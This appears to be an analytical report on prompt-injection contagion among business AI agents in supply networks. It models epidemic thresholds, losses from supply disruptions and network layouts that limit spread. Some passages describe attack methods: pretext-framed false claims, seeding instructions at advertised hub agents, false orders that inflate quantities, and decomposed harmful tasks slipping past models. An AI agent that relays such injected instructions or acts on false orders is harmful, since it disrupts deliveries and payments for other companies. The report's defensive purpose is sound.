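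In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the infected share reaches zero when people clean up 67% of infected agents per cycle for Kimi-K2.5, or 81% for Minimax-M2.5. Whether that is achievable depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection doesn't specify. Cleaning up two thirds of infected agents might be easy over a month but would be very hard within an hour. The formula therefore doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that cleaning up more often cannot prevent a widespread infection on its own.

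The projection also assumes that all agents have the same number of contacts, but this has little effect on the 95% figure. With the Kimi-K2.5 rates, about 94% of members are infected in the long run on the 45-member example network, where contacts are very unequal. When infection is so much faster than clean-up, nearly all members of almost any connected network end up infected. Unequal contacts matter more near the threshold, as with the freight platform.

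A second assumption is that all agents are equally susceptible. In a supply network, many contacts will be people, fixed-rule software or agents that resist the instruction. If only one agent in ten can catch it, the formula with the average success rate of 63% gives a long-run infection of about 8% of all agents, or four fifths of the susceptible ones. But this result depends on every agent meeting five randomly chosen others in each cycle, so that an infected agent eventually meets another susceptible one.

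If each agent instead always deals with the same five partners, the first infected agent has only 0.5 susceptible contacts on average. Each agent infected later has 0.4, because one of its five contacts is the agent that infected it. Even if every attempt succeeded, the outbreak would reach fewer than two agents on average, including the first. Agents on a public chat channel may well keep meeting strangers, but most companies' agents write to a fairly stable list of partners. For the foreseeable future, these stable lists protect supply networks more than anything else in the projection.

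The third assumption is that the instruction doesn't weaken from hop to hop, although it did in the direct-message chains. If an infected agent infected 4.2 others in total at the start, and each hop reduced this number by a fifth, agents seven hops from the start would infect fewer than one other each. The outbreak would end after about 1,100 infections instead of taking over a population of 40,000. But a company can't rely on this weakening, because quoted email threads preserve the instruction's wording.

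### Whether these models fit agents at all

Epidemic models describe viruses that behave the same way at every contact. They might not fit agents, which read, reason and respond to context. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *From Spark to Fire*. In groups of five agents, they injected a random codeword into one agent's text and recorded which agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each of four layouts, then fitted β and δ to the average curve.

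| Layout | Largest eigenvalue | Fitted β per round | Fitted δ per round | Infected after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one agent in the middle | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | Depends on the links drawn | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The curves fit well, with typical errors of about 3 to 7 percentage points, but this supports the model less than it appears to. The researchers adjusted two numbers to match four points on each curve, and every curve rises and then levels off, a shape many other models would reproduce just as well. They also started the model with the infection spread evenly over all five agents, at the level observed after the first round, so the fit doesn't test the stage the threshold applies to, when only one agent is infected.

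A bigger problem is that β changes with the layout and is 2.5 times as high in the chain as in the fully linked group. It should be about the same in all four layouts, because in theory β describes only how easily one agent infects another, and the network accounts for everything else. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent with a single source relies on it more heavily than an agent with four. A company that measures β between two of its agents can't assume that the value will hold in a network with a different shape.

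The fitted δ is close to zero throughout, but five rounds are too few to measure recovery. In later tests on a star layout, Xie and colleagues added software that checked claims before passing them on. With the software at its strictest setting, the false claim reached only 4% of the agents. Yet the fitted δ was zero, which puts any positive β above the threshold, so the formula still predicted growth. A threshold calculated from a short trial can therefore be wrong because the trial ended too soon to observe recovery.

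The threshold shows whether an outbreak will end, but not how far it will spread first. In the one-way chain, text can never return to an agent it has left, so the largest eigenvalue is 0 and the formula predicts that every outbreak dies out. The outbreak does end, but only after running the length of the chain, and in the trials the codeword reached 92% of the agents. Where messages flow mainly in one direction, as when customers return nothing except acceptance codes, a company should multiply the transmission probabilities along each route to see how far an instruction might get.

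The codeword was also an easy test, because it carried no request and an agent only had to repeat it to count as infected. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to records of attacks with false claims on six popular software frameworks for teams of agents, the typical error rose to about 17 percentage points. Two frameworks with the same star layout had β values of 0.22 and 0.47, and the claim ended up in 42% of results on one and nearly all results on the other. The wording of the claim mattered even more. A plainly stated claim seldom reached the final result, but a claim with a plausible pretext did so in at least three quarters of runs on five of the six frameworks.

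The theory's prediction that hubs matter far more than other members as starting points held up well. On the two star frameworks, an error that began with the central agent reached all the agents, while one that began at the edge reached 10% of them on one framework and 16% on the other.

Xie and colleagues describe their version of the threshold as a heuristic for early analysis, not "a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor". Wu and colleagues add that testing how often agents misbehave isn't enough to calculate R, because R also depends on how often agents make contact and how quickly they recover. Nobody has published measurements of either for agents in a supply network.

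The models also give an infected agent the same chance of success at every attempt, which doesn't match the results of retries on OpenClaw. Some contacts may therefore never become infected, and a longer infection may add less to R than the formula implies.

The calculation is therefore more useful to a company for comparison than for forecasting. The company can run the same network with and without a platform, or with lower transmission on one type of link, and see which change affects R most. Despite all these errors, an estimated R of 0.2 probably means the outbreak would die out, and an estimate of 12 probably means it would grow. An estimate between about 0.5 and 2 is too close to 1 to tell, so it would be prudent to plan as though the outbreak could grow.

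## Estimating lost orders and production

The reproduction number indicates whether an outbreak can grow, but it doesn't measure the losses the outbreak causes. An infected agent that only adds a stray line to its emails does almost no damage, while one that cancels orders or sends trucks to the wrong address can leave another company without parts, even if that company has no agents.

Such losses spread through a disruption cascade. In an instruction cascade, an instruction can reach the tenth company at full strength because each infected agent makes a new copy, but a shortage is divided among the customers it affects. If a factory fails to ship 500 hinges, its customers are short 500 hinges in total. Stock delays the shortage, and a customer that can buy the same hinge elsewhere may avoid it. But a missing hinge can hold up a cabinet worth a hundred times as much, so the value of the losses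 can still grow as they spread.

### A five-day stoppage, day by day

Hallegatte (2008) published a model for estimating the cost of Hurricane Katrina. *Propagation of negative shocks across nation-wide firm networks* (Inoue and Todo, 2019) adapted it to 1.1 million Japanese companies with 5.1 million supply links. Each company goes through four steps every simulated day.

1. It orders parts. If it normally uses *A* of a part each day, holds *S* in stock and aims to hold *n* days' worth, and if yesterday's demand was *d* times the normal level, its order is *Ad* + (*nAd* − *S*)/6. The first term replaces what it expects to use, and the second closes a sixth of the gap between actual and target stock.
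2. It produces as much as its capacity, its customers' demand and its scarcest part allow. With half a day's worth of hinges it can make half a day's cabinets, however much wood it has.
3. If it can't fill every order, it rations. All customers receive the same share of their usual volume, and those that ordered extra get more only after it has filled the other orders.
4. It updates its stock by adding deliveries and subtracting what it used.

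Suppose that a furniture maker uses 100 hinges a day and aims to keep three days of stock, and that its only hinge distributor stops for five days. Inoue and Todo calculate a company's orders from the demand it met the day before, so a company that had stopped completely would order nothing and never restart. This example changes their model so that the furniture maker keeps ordering based on the demand it faces.

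| Day | Hinges in stock | Ordered | Delivered | Furniture output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 117 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 100 | 133 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 0 | 150 | 100 | 0% |
| 7 | 100 | 133 | 100 | 100% |

The furniture maker loses three days of output. In the model, hinges that arrive today can't be used until tomorrow, so three days of stock cover only a two-day stoppage. If the furniture maker could use hinges on arrival, it would lose two days. Its stock also stays at one day's worth because the distributor can't deliver more than its normal volume, so even a one-day stoppage would halt production again.

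If every company further down the chain also holds three days of stock, the furniture maker's customer loses one day and the next company loses none. The stoppage gets shorter at each step, but it can spread to more companies. If the distributor has 100 customers like the furniture maker, those customers lose 300 days of output in total, compared with the distributor's five.

Losses depend as much on replacement supplies as on stock. If half the hinges came from a second supplier that kept delivering its usual amount, the furniture maker would lose only half a day. The model treats all products from one industry as interchangeable, so it overstates how easily a company can replace them. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) reports that when Inoue and Todo later defined inputs by product instead of industry, the simulated share of inactive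 companies rose from about 11% to 23%.

The amount of stock is also partly a guess. Inoue and Todo assumed an average target of 15 days' stock without data to support it. *The propagation of economic impacts through supply chains*, which uses a version of the model fitted to the 2011 Japanese earthquake, assumes nine days. A company can get a better figure by looking up its own stock of each part.

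### Losses after natural disasters

Natural disasters provide the best evidence of how far shortages spread, because they hit some suppliers and miss others for reasons unrelated to their customers. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied 41 American disasters between 1980 and 2013 that each did more than $1 billion of damage, in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*. They compared the sales growth of 2,051 customer companies when a disaster had hit a supplier and when none had. To avoid counting direct damage, they left out customers within 300 miles of the supplier.

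A disaster at a supplier reduced the customer's sales growth by two to three percentage points, from an average of about 10%. This effect was disproportionately large, since the suppliers in the data accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs on average. It peaked three to four quarters after the disaster, and sales didn't rebound, which suggests that the customers had lost the sales for good.

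Almost all of the effect came from suppliers that were hard to replace. When the supplier made specialised goods, its customers' growth fell by four to five percentage points. When it made standard goods, the fall was about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The customer's other suppliers also lost sales if the disaster had hit a specialised supplier, presumably because a factory that lacks one part stops buying the rest. Altogether, for each dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost another $2.40.

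*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) traces the effects of the 2011 earthquake through the trading links of roughly half of Japan's companies. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output. The paper compares companies at different distances from the disaster area in the supply network with those further away in the network.

| Relation to a company in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
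|---|---|
| Customer | 3.8 |
| Supplier | 3.1 |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 |

The effect faded much more slowly with distance than in the five-day example. Long stoppages at hard-to-replace suppliers are one likely reason. The typical company in the affected area stopped for only five days, according to figures that Inoue and Todo cite. But the chipmaker Renesas took three months to recover, which held up car factories that the earthquake had not damaged.

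Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year, and that the reduction would have been 0.21 points, less than half as large, without trading links between the disaster area and the rest of the country.

Simulations can give much larger figures. In another Inoue and Todo study, which simulated the same earthquake, indirect losses were more than 100 times the direct ones. The two studies measure losses differently, but this can hardly explain the whole gap. Models with fixed trading links leave out much of what companies do in a crisis, such as finding new suppliers. In Inoue and Todo's 2019 simulations, damaged companies also never recovered, and a direct loss of 0.5% of output grew to 8% after 30 days and 48% after 200. These simulations are more useful for comparing companies than for estimating losses from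 an outbreak that lasts a week or two.

### Why a few companies carry most of the risk

In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022) simulated the failure of each of 91,595 Hungarian companies in turn. They built the network from tax records and divided each company's inputs into essential and non-essential ones. For example, a tyre factory stops at once without rubber but can carry on for a while without consultants. They also assumed that companies with a small market share are easier to replace.

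The failure of any one of 32 companies affected about 23% of national output. Only 165 companies affected more than 1%, and the median company affected less than 0.0002%. The top 32 accounted for 45% of the total risk, which is the sum of the effects of every company's failure.

About two thirds of the 32 companies depend on one another so heavily that if one fails, the others fail too. The rest supply this group, and some of them are small, so size is a poor guide to which companies' failures would do the most damage. Only 20 of the top 32 companies in 2016 were still in the top 32 in 2017.

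Inoue and Todo found a less extreme concentration in Japan. They ran 7,332 simulations, removing one company in each. The loss was under 0.001% of a year's output in 87% of the simulations, but over 10% in 9.7% of them. The share with large losses is probably that high because the simulations ran for a whole year without recovery. When Diem and colleagues ignored how easily customers could replace a supplier, the group of most dangerous companies grew from 32 to 743, which is still under 1% of the total.

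All 32 of the most dangerous Hungarian companies are in physical production, including energy, electronics and machinery repair. This result follows largely from Diem and colleagues' assumption that all services, including freight, are non-essential in the short term. It is therefore weak evidence that a freight platform or a wholesaler, which may be a hub for messages, matters little for production. A furniture maker whose hinges are stuck in a warehouse for lack of a truck needs freight as much as it needs the hinges.

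### NotPetya and Jaguar Land Rover

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that made computers' data permanently unreadable. It got into companies through accounting software that businesses in Ukraine used for tax reporting, then spread through the networks of multinationals with Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days.

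Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, identified eight listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck. These companies reported about $1.8 billion in costs. The researchers used data on almost a million trading relationships to estimate that the companies' customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, about four times the costs the companies reported. The losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers.

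Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on their customers' customers. So NotPetya's disruption spread widely but apparently only to direct customers, whereas the earthquake's also reached customers' customers. Affected customers drew on cash and bank credit, which let them maintain investment and employment. Afterwards they were more likely to find new suppliers and to drop those the attack had hit.

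Missed deliveries are only one way an attack can hurt trading partners. In a discussion of the NotPetya study, Gofman (2020) adds trade credit, where companies give each other time to pay, and direct contact between computer systems. Trade credit matters here because many companies are having agents handle their invoices. If a company's invoicing agent is infected or switched off, the company may still receive every part on time, but its suppliers go unpaid.

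The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems in late August 2025 after a cyberattack that did not involve AI agents, and its UK factories stood idle for five weeks from 1 September. The company's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued on 25 September, describes how it was restoring its invoicing systems and clearing a backlog of payments to suppliers.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies such incidents, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Wells, 2025), and affected about 5,000 organisations. The attack hit only Jaguar Land Rover, according to the car dealers' association NFDA, and the other organisations were harmed through lost trade. The carmaker bore over half the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack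 revealed*. The others therefore lost less than £190,000 each on average, though some small suppliers could still have come close to failing.

| Event | Others' losses for each 1 lost directly |
|---|---|
| American disasters, 1980–2013 | 2.4 (customers only) |
| Japanese earthquake, 2011 | About 1.2 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 4 (customers only) |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Less than 1 (UK only) |

The figures measure different things, including sales, profits and economic growth, so they are only a rough guide. The low figure for Jaguar Land Rover makes sense because a carmaker sells mostly to motorists, so few companies need its cars to make their own products. For a first estimate, a company could assume its trading partners would lose between one and four times as much as it would. It should use a higher figure if it is the only maker of a part.

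An infected agent may also do less harm than malware that wipes computers. When such malware hit Maersk, the company lost only 20% of its volume because staff handled the rest by hand. A company can switch off an infected agent and work by hand too, if it still has people who know how.

### False orders that need no copying

An attacker can also disrupt a supply network without an instruction that spreads. One false message may be enough if companies change genuine orders in response.

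*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales, and vary more the further a company is from the final customer. The paper traces the effect to four causes.

- Companies treat a large order as a sign of lasting demand and raise their own forecasts.
- When goods are scarce, customers order more than they need in the hope of getting a bigger share.
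- Companies save up small needs and place one large order.
- Companies buy ahead when prices are low and then stop buying.

A false message could trigger most of these. For example, a fake warning of a hinge shortage would encourage over-ordering, and a fake discount would encourage buying ahead.

The model's ordering rule shows how the effect grows. Suppose the furniture maker, the hinge distributor and the hinge factory each aim for nine days of stock and normally order 100 units a day. One day a false message convinces the furniture maker's agent that demand has risen by 10%, but the agent learns the truth the next day. Each supplier reacts a day after its customer and has enough capacity to fill the larger orders.

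| Company | Order in response to the false rise | Order one day later |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker, for hinges | 125 | 96 |
| Distributor, for hinges | 167 | 82 |
| Hinge factory, for steel | 278 | 33 |

The furniture maker orders 25 extra hinges, 10 to meet the supposed demand and 15 to build a larger stock. The distributor mistakes the increase for real demand, and it also has to replace the extra hinges it has just shipped. By the time the error reaches the steel mill, a false 10% rise in demand has almost tripled an order, and the next order falls to a third of normal.

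Real swings are usually smaller, because few factories can raise output by two thirds overnight and an experienced buyer would question such an order. Ferrari (2022), in *Inventories, Demand Shocks Propagation and Amplification in Supply Chains*, found that industries far from the consumer respond to changes in final demand up to three times as strongly as producers of finished goods. Agents that reorder automatically could increase this amplification if they react faster than people and nobody limits how much an order can change in a day.

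Only the first message in this example is false. The distributor and the factory each receive genuine orders from a partner, so a filter has no injected text to find. Limiting order fields to numbers blocks injected instructions but not inflated quantities. A company therefore needs to check for implausible quantities as well as suspicious wording.

### Combining the two cascades

To estimate the cost of an outbreak, a company can multiply three numbers for each company on its map and add up the results:

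chance of infection × chance that the infection stops deliveries × loss if deliveries stop

The contact network and the transmission probabilities give the first number, and the stock calculation gives the third. Nobody appears to have measured the second for business agents. It could be low, because an instruction may lose its harmful part as it spreads, and many agents don't control deliveries.

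The 45-member example network shows how much the third number can vary. Assume that each of the 40 suppliers adds €5,000 of value a day, half through each of its two buyers. Assume also that each of the four buyers adds €100,000 a day and holds three days' stock of every part, and that nobody makes up for lost production later.

| Event | Members that stop working | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 suppliers stop for two days | 20 | €200,000 |
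| One supplier of an irreplaceable part stops for five days | 1 | €910,000 |
| The freight platform stops for five days | 1 | €2,200,000 |
| The platform stops for five days, but companies arrange 80% of deliveries by phone | 1 | €200,000 |

The 20 suppliers lose two days each, but their buyers have enough stock to carry on. The single supplier loses only €25,000, but its two buyers lose three days each, which costs them €600,000 in total, and their other suppliers lose €285,000 in orders. If that supplier has a 20% chance of infection and one infection in ten stops deliveries for five days, the expected loss across all these companies is €18,200.

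When the platform stops, no supplier can ship anything for five days and all four buyers run out of parts. Arranging most deliveries by phone prevents over 90% of the loss, because the buyers' stock covers the remaining shortfall if that shortfall is spread evenly over all parts. Disconnecting the platform to contain an outbreak would cause as large a loss as an infection that stopped it.

Inoue and Todo simulated an equal amount of damage spread over different numbers of companies. Output fell fastest when 5,000 companies lost all their capacity and slowest when 50,000 companies lost a tenth of theirs. A customer can cover a small loss of supply from its stock, but a complete stoppage of one part eventually halts production of everything that needs it.

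The number of infected companies is therefore a poor measure of losses. An outbreak below the epidemic threshold can cause larger losses than one above it if it reaches a critical supplier. In Hungary, a cascade through ten companies chosen at random would have about a 0.35% chance of including one of the 32 most dangerous ones. With 1,000 companies, the chance would be about 30%. Real cascades don't spread at random, so a company should check whether its irreplaceable suppliers are among the companies that an injected instruction would reach early.

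The loss estimates above may be too low because an instruction cascade could stop a supplier and its replacement in the same week. After a local disaster, a customer can often turn to a competing supplier that the disaster missed. Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo (2022) found that companies with diverse sources of supply passed on 60–70% less of a shock because they could switch temporarily. But two competing hinge makers often sell to the same furniture maker, whose infected agent writes to both.

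## Choosing a network layout that limits spread

A company can partly choose which agents exchange messages with its own, though it can't control how its partners' agents behave. It can buy each part from one supplier or two, book freight through a portal or by phone, and give all its correspondence to one agent or divide it among several. These choices change the largest eigenvalue of the contact network, and therefore the transmission probability at which outbreaks start to grow.

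### Four layouts for 45 members

The table compares four ways to connect 45 members. Text can pass both ways along every contact, and the transmission probability is the same everywhere.

| Layout | Contacts | Largest eigenvalue | Outbreaks can grow above a transmission probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, where each member has two neighbours | 45 | 2 | 33% |
| Star, where 44 members deal only with the centre | 44 | 6.6 | 13% |
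| Example network with its freight platform | 124 | 10 | 9% |
| Everyone in contact with everyone | 990 | 44 | 2.2% |

The star has one fewer contact than the ring, but its threshold is less than half the ring's because the centre can infect 44 others. The arrangement of contacts can therefore matter more than their number. At a transmission probability of 2%, outbreaks die out in all four layouts, although this is only just below the threshold for the layout where everyone is in contact with everyone else. At 20%, they die out only in the ring.

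### Speed, size and starting point

Two outbreaks with the same R can spread at very different speeds. If agents write to each other every hour and people clean up an infected agent within a day, R could be the same as for agents that write once a week and stay infected for months, but the faster outbreak leaves much less time to respond. Speed also depends on distance, and an instruction can get from any member of the star to any other within two hops but needs 22 to reach the far side of the ring.

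The eigenvalue is also a poor guide to how many companies an outbreak reaches. If members of the ring become immune when they recover, an outbreak with a transmission probability of 55% reaches only 3.4 of them on average, including the first, even though R is about 2.4. It stays small because each newly infected member has only one neighbour besides the one that infected it. The eigenvalue also doesn't show the benefit of dividing a network into separate groups. An outbreak can never leave the group it starts in, but the eigenvalue is the same for one group of 11 companies as for a hundred identical groups.

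Where an outbreak starts can greatly affect how far it spreads. In the star, with a transmission probability of 20% and immunity after recovery, an outbreak starting at the centre infects 9.8 members on average. One starting at the edge infects an average of 2.9, because four times out of five it never reaches the centre.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested something similar in their six-agent programming project. In one layout, the agent they had infected could message all five others. In the other, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the belief in the second layout, because the intermediary usually failed to pass it on. Assuming the other five could all message one another, the largest eigenvalue fell only from 5 to about 4.1, which was too small a change to predict such a big drop. However, the researchers had tuned the beliefs on the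 first layout, and an attacker who tuned them to get past an intermediary might do better.

### Hubs are the riskiest members and the best place to inspect

Making an agent immune has the same effect on the eigenvalue as removing it from the contact network. In the example network, making the freight platform's agent immune lowers the eigenvalue from 10 to 6.3. Making one buyer's agent immune instead lowers it to 9.4, and one supplier's agent to 9.9. A security budget that covers only one member should therefore go to the platform.

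Even an imperfect filter at the platform helps. If it stops four out of five of the injected instructions that the platform's agent would otherwise send on, the eigenvalue falls to 7.3, which gives almost three quarters of the benefit of removing the platform. But the filter doesn't cover the 80 direct contacts between buyers and suppliers, where an outbreak can still grow if the transmission probability is above 14%.

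Experiments with language models also show that hubs have an outsized influence, although these experiments measured opinions, not injected instructions. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to agree on one of two words. The agents followed response patterns that earlier researchers extracted from four language models. After all the agents settled on one word, Passaro and colleagues replaced some of them with agents that always insisted on the other.

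In a network with large hubs, the median share of insistent agents needed to change everyone's word was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) found that a single agent can take over a whole group's opinion if it is stubborn and persuasive enough. How much an agent affects the outcome depends partly on its influence over the other agents, which comes largely from the network layout.

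An attacker can start at a hub without a map of the network, because hubs such as freight portals and large wholesalers advertise for business. Disconnecting hubs is also the quickest way to cut off an outbreak, but it interrupts the deliveries that depend on them.

### Why experiments disagree about dense networks

Few experiments that compare layouts use instructions that spread. The tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues do, and so does *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), in which injected instructions passed through several agents and succeeded in 40–78% of attempts across five layouts.

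The other experiments measured errors or opinions. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) and *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) both tracked false claims among six agents. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) measured whether three agents that judged one another's work picked up a preference for a style of reasoning, such as working step by step. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) replaced some agents' answers with biased ones in tasks such as predicting a person's income, then counted how many later answers changed.

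| Source | What spreads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Self-spreading beliefs | Much less adoption through an intermediary than with everyone in contact |
| Jamshidi | False claims | R of 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 with everyone in contact, 1.21 with hubs |
| Niu and colleagues | False claims | First agent misleads 0.67 others with two contacts, 1.33 with four, 1.67 with five |
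| Liu | Preferences | Fade in a chain; eigenvalue of 1.39 with everyone in contact |
| Chataigner and colleagues | Biased answers | Most changes in chains and rings, fewer in dense networks |
| Passaro and colleagues | Choice of a word | Dense networks harder to overturn, for most models |

The first four rows suggest that more contacts mean more spread, but some of these results are weak evidence for this. Niu and colleagues told each agent how reliable its sources were, and the model, grok-4.3, followed those figures in all 420 decisions. In every layout, a third of the exposed agents adopted the claim, so the test mainly confirms that more contacts mean more exposure.

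Jamshidi's figure for hubs is puzzling. A network with hubs has fewer links than one where every agent is linked to every other, so each link must have passed on false claims more often. Jamshidi's formula for adoption includes a term for the agents' positions in the network, so the model's assumptions may explain part of the result.

Liu's eigenvalue of 1.39 doesn't show that the preferences were above an epidemic threshold. Liu set each agent's influence on itself to 1, so any influence between agents pushes the eigenvalue above 1. Even judges that decided by coin flip produced 1.19. Without the self-influence, the eigenvalue is 0.39. In the chain, less than 2% of the preference survived three hops. That figure is the product of three numbers below 1 and excludes self-influence, so it isn't directly comparable with the eigenvalue of 1.39.

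Chataigner et al. and Passaro et al. found the opposite pattern, probably because their agents received several answers to the same question. An agent with many contacts can weigh one biased answer against several unbiased ones, while an agent in a chain receives only its predecessor's answer. In Passaro et al.'s simulations, it typically took 12% of the agents to overturn the word that GPT-4o preferred when each agent had four contacts, and 17% when all the agents were in contact with each other. Llama 3.1 showed the reverse, with 31% needed when each agent had four contacts and 24% when all were in contact.

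Trade messages seldom allow this kind of correction. When a distributor emails a carrier about a missing load, no other company sends the carrier a version to compare it with. Extra partners are therefore likely to help an injected instruction spread, because they add exposure without making correction easier. False claims about market prices may be different, since a purchasing agent can compare several suppliers' quotes.

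### Two suppliers for every part

A layout that contains outbreaks well can be bad for production. Suppose each buyer in the example network needs ten parts. With 20 suppliers, each buyer can get every part from two suppliers. If each buyer instead had only one supplier per part, and each supplier served only one buyer, the network without the platform would split into four groups of 11.

| | One supplier per part | Two suppliers per part |
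|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Outbreaks can grow above a transmission probability of | 24% | 14% |
| Most companies an outbreak can reach | 11 | 44 |
| Chance that a buyer runs out of a part in a given year | 18% | 0.4% |

The last row assumes that each supplier has a 2% chance a year of a stoppage longer than the buyer's stock can cover, and that suppliers fail independently. But an outbreak could stop both suppliers of a part at once. If the second supplier also stops in one of every five cases where the first does, the buyer's risk rises from 0.4% to about 4%, which is still much lower than with one supplier.

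Containment conflicts most with having a second supplier when the transmission probability is 20%, because R is 0.8 with one supplier per part and 1.6 with two. At 2%, outbreaks die out either way, so companies have no reason to give up the second supplier. At 55%, R is above 1 either way. Cutting the number of suppliers would limit how far an outbreak could spread but wouldn't stop it growing within a group.

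Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, explain why several sources matter so much when production has many stages. In their model, each company needs *m* different parts and has *n* possible suppliers for each one. The suppliers need parts too, and each trading relationship works with probability *x*. If there are very many stages, the share *r* of companies that can produce satisfies

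r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

Here *xr* is the chance that a given supplier can produce and deliver. The outer bracket is the chance that at least one of a part's *n* suppliers delivers, and it is raised to the power *m* because every part is needed.

Suppose that each company needs two parts. With only one supplier for each part, production eventually stops everywhere if relationships work even slightly less than 100% of the time, because every stage adds another chance of failure. With two suppliers for each part, production can continue as long as relationships work at least 84% of the time, and with three, the minimum falls to 65%.

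Production collapses suddenly when *x* falls below the limit. With two suppliers for each part, 79% of companies can still produce when *x* is 84.4%, but none can if it drops any lower. Real networks have a limited number of stages, so they would fail less abruptly. The paper also shows that companies' own choices can bring them close to the limit, because each one invests in its relationships without counting the benefit to others.

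A small problem that affects every relationship at once can therefore be more dangerous than the failure of a few suppliers. An outbreak could cause such a problem if it led many companies to stop trusting one another's messages in the same week.

Niu and colleagues analyse a similar conflict within teams of agents. They call a network reliable if a majority vote among an agent and its contacts is accurate enough, regardless of how well it delivers goods. This requires each agent to have at least *k* contacts. If each contact adds a fixed amount *c* to R, then R is at least *ck* in any network that meets this minimum, so a network can be both reliable and resistant to spread only if *ck* is below 1.

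In one of their examples, agents that are right 65% of the time need 16 contacts to reach 90% accuracy. If *c* is 0.04, R can be as low as 0.64. If *c* is 0.08, R is at least 1.28, so no network that reaches 90% accuracy is below the threshold. The equivalent limit in the table above is a transmission probability of 14%, the highest at which buyers can have two suppliers for every part and still expect outbreaks to die out.

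The conflict largely disappears if each agent sends the same total number of messages however many contacts it has. An agent with more contacts then sends fewer messages to each, and Niu and colleagues prove that R is the same in every layout. In their simulations, the chance of a large outbreak still depended somewhat on the number of contacts, ranging from 16% to 28% when agents were most susceptible. An infected agent may send far more messages than usual, so the limit only works if software outside the agent enforces it.

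### Separate agents for separate customers

The goods map and the message map differ, so a company can sometimes divide its messages without giving up a trading partner. Suppose each of the 40 suppliers runs two agents, one for each buyer, and the two never read the same free text. Without the platform, the contact network then splits into four groups, each with one buyer's agent and 20 suppliers' agents. The largest eigenvalue falls from 6.3 to 4.5, the threshold rises from 14% to 18%, and no outbreak can reach more than 21 agents. Every buyer still has two suppliers for each part.

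The two agents can share stock levels and delivery dates as numbers. Keeping everything else separate is difficult, because a shared inbox or a remarks field in a common order record would let text pass between the groups unnoticed. A supplier with hundreds of small customers could divide them into a few groups, with one agent per group, instead of running an agent for each customer.

Splitting a single task between agents can be riskier. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested harmful requests from users, not injected instructions. GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks when it worked alone. When a coordinating agent divided the work among four specialists, the specialists completed 31%, because each step looked harmless without the rest of the task. Other ways of dividing the work reduced the rate, and the researchers concluded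 that no design was always safer. An agent that handles everything for one customer can see the whole conversation.

### Several platforms instead of one

Replacing the freight platform with two smaller ones reduces spread only if companies don't join both. If each platform serves two buyers and 20 suppliers, the largest eigenvalue of the example network falls from 10 to 8.5. If all 44 companies join both platforms, it rises to 12.4 instead, because the network has two hubs of the original size.

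Joining both platforms lets companies keep shipping when one fails. They could get most of this benefit from an emergency account on the second platform with no agent connected to it. Buyers could also choose suppliers so that the two sources of each part normally use different platforms. If one platform stopped, half the usual supply of every part could still arrive, so production would not have to stop completely.

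### Links that carry free text one way

A platform could read free text from companies but reply only with codes, times and prices. This would lower the largest eigenvalue of the example network to 6.3, the same as removing the platform, because the platform's agent couldn't pass on an instruction it received. The eigenvalue would also be 6.3 if the platform sent free text but never read any. But then an instruction that reached the platform's agent another way, perhaps through one of its tools, could spread to all 44 companies.

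An injected instruction could still travel far through one-way links in the permitted direction. Attacks with false claims succeeded about 95% of the time on the two one-way frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested. One-way links are also impractical for unusual problems that need a conversation, such as a damaged load. A company could use these links only for routine confirmations and have a person handle the rest.

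### Different models in different places

Using a mix of models helps most if the strongest ones are in the best-connected positions. In the example network without the platform, suppose that the buyers' agents have a 2% chance of catching an instruction from an infected supplier, while the suppliers' agents have a 55% chance of catching it from an infected buyer. R is then

√(20 × 0.55 × 2 × 0.02) ≈ 0.66

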